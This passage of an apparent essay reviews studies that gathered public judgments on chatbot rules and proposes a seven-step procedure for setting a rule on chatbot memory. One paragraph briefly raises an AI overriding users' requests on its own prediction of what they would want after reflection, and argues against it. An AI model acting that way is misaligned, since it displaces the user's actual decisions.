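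Choices had the greatest advantage over written instructions among people who often made inconsistent choices of this kind. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. They may instead have written instructions that expressed a principle they believed in, but made choices that departed from it. In that case, the instructions might be the better guide to what they would endorse.

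The experiment is a reason to collect judgments about specific cases alongside any written rule about memory. If someone approves a rule against secret memory but keeps choosing replies like A, she may not have noticed that A used its memory, or she may want an exception she hasn't managed to put into words. The developer can show her the conflict and ask which explanation is right.

Models also differ in how they handle conflicting evidence. When given both the choices and the instructions, and the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A developer who gives a model both rules and examples should therefore test which it follows.

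### What developers have asked the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the training principles came from snap judgments about rules. Researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had 1,002 Americans vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, participants could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

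The researchers sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. This excluded statements that one group liked and the other rejected. The researchers then turned the statements that passed into training instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution of the time, and did about equally well in language and maths.

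Participants could read one another's statements but didn't have to give reasons or reconsider a vote. Huang and colleagues recommend allowing more time for deliberation, especially in communities with little experience of generative AI. Their moderators dropped demands that training alone couldn't meet, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. They might have dropped a demand for a memory notice for the same reason, since such a notice depends partly on the software around the model.

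OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that asked participants for more thought. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices, and rated criteria for a good reply. OpenAI also had a language model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. A researcher and a reasoning model each used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some of them.

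The study asked people to reflect but didn't test whether reflection changed their answers. Participants ranked the replies before rating the criteria, and OpenAI describes no second ranking. OpenAI also says that participants judged replies without weighing principles against each other, and that better methods would give them more context and more time to deliberate. The company didn't go back to participants to ask whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. That check was important because it is uncertain whether a general rule can be correctly inferred from rankings of replies.

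*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the public dataset of criteria from the study. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. On a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, people wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. Such criteria fall between judgments about cases and judgments about rules, because they express a principle but apply it to only one prompt.

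To test whether the criteria captured people's preferences, the researchers had 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. When two replies had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of pairs. Combining rankings averages out much of people's individual taste and inconsistency, so the group is easier to predict than any one person.

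This test showed that the criteria contain useful information about what people prefer, but it did not show whether writing or rating them changed anyone's mind. A developer who wants to turn the criteria into rules also has to resolve conflicts between them. For a prompt about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion was that the model should not add religious commentary unless asked, while another was that it should explain the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues produced a shorter version of the dataset with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

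Neither the 2024 project nor OpenAI's study measured the effect of reflection. Meta's 2023 forum did, but it didn't produce training labels. So none of these projects shows how a chatbot trained on considered answers would differ from one trained on the same people's snap answers.

OpenAI's current Model Spec addresses considered wishes, but only those of a user in conversation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she "might eventually decide" as a decision she has made. According to Newsroom America, the model also should not take a side just because it thinks the user wants to hear that side, though a user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective.

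One instruction that did fairly well in the 2023 survey would have an AI do what it believes its users would do after thinking for a very long time. OpenAI's position is more cautious, and with good reason, because a model that acts on its own prediction of what someone would want if they were wiser can justify overriding almost any request. The same objection applies to a developer who predicts what the public would want after reflection and writes that into a rule without asking anyone.

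A specification also contains case judgments, given as examples. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model how to make difficult decisions. Considered judgments would be most useful for choosing examples of close cases, where people's first answers are least stable.

### Asking again after people have used the answer

People who rate a chatbot's advice before acting on it are guessing at its consequences, however carefully they answer. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* tested a browser extension called BITE, which prompts people to rate a chatbot's reply soon after receiving it and again after something related has happened. The second prompt appears when the person opens an email that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. Someone who asked for travel advice might see it when they open a booking confirmation.

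Eight people were paid $40 to $100 each to use the extension for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed for 40 of the conversations, falling in 32 of them. The average fall was 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's description, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another raised their accuracy rating after reading several papers on the subject.

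Trust was the only one of five reported measures to change significantly. If nothing had really changed, five independent tests would still produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. Clarity ratings fell in 29 conversations and rose in none, but this result was not significant (p = 0.068). The test probably compared one average per person, and only a few people had changed their ratings.

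The study also had no group that gave second ratings without a related email, so ordinary wavering could account for some of the changes. An email doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice, either. Most of the conversations were about homework, where people may discover a mistake within days, whereas a secret exposed by a chatbot's memory might take months to do any harm.

Still, asking users again later is a good idea because they can then answer from experience, which a reflection prompt can't give them. A user who has lived with each version of the memory rule knows how often the reminders annoy her and whether anyone else has seen her conversations. Her answer shouldn't automatically replace the earlier ones, because she may have got used to something she should have rejected. If the harm is rare, most users will never experience it, so the developer will have to tell them how often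 it happens.

### A procedure for one rule

A team could decide on the memory rule in seven steps, with several chances to stop early. The sample sizes and limits are suggestions, and a rule with more serious consequences would need larger samples and stricter limits.

1. **Decide what would change the decision.** The team writes two or three versions of the rule and about a dozen cases that the versions would decide differently. It also publishes the smallest shift in opinion that would matter, such as 10 percentage points, and a limit on how many times it will ask. It can stop here if the law already settles the question. If the rule affects only the user who chooses it, a setting is better than a survey.
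2. **Collect snap answers.** Some 800 people judge the rule and the cases, in random order. If at least 85% agree on the rule and their case judgments fit it, the team can adopt it. American opposition to secret memory rose by 16 points over a whole weekend, so a short prompt is unlikely to overturn such a large majority.
3. **Test reflection.** The team randomly assigns half of these people to write reasons for and against their answer, and the other half to write about a recent journey. Everyone then answers again. At 10 minutes per person, this costs about $2,070 in pay. With 400 people per group, the margin of error on the difference in support is about 7 points. If support falls by 2 points more among those who reflected, the plausible range runs from a 9-point fall to a 5-point rise. That rules out a 10-point shift, so the team can stop and use the snap answers.
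4. **Check a larger or uncertain shift.** A week later, both groups answer again without a prompt, and new participants get prompts with different wording. If the shift fades or depends on the wording, there is no settled considered answer to turn into a rule. The team should then choose the version whose mistakes are easiest to undo. For memory, this means telling users, since a company can drop an unnecessary notice but can't make an exposed secret private again.
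5. **Show people the draft.** Participants read the rule next to cases it allows and forbids, including popular replies it would rule out. They say whether it matches what they meant, the check that OpenAI left out in 2025. If many say no, the team redrafts the rule once, and if the new draft also fails, it takes the question to a forum with independent experts.
6. **Build the rule into the system.** The team removes training comparisons in which the winning reply breaks the rule, then tests the model on cases it hasn't seen. If the model still uses memory without telling users, the feature stays off.
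7. **Retest after use.** After a month, the team asks a random sample of users about the rule and the original cases, together with other people who share their devices. It includes users who have turned memory off, because they may have had the worst experiences. If opinion has moved by less than the limit from the first step, the team keeps the rule and sets a date for the next review. Otherwise it starts again, adding the problems that people reported to the list of cases.
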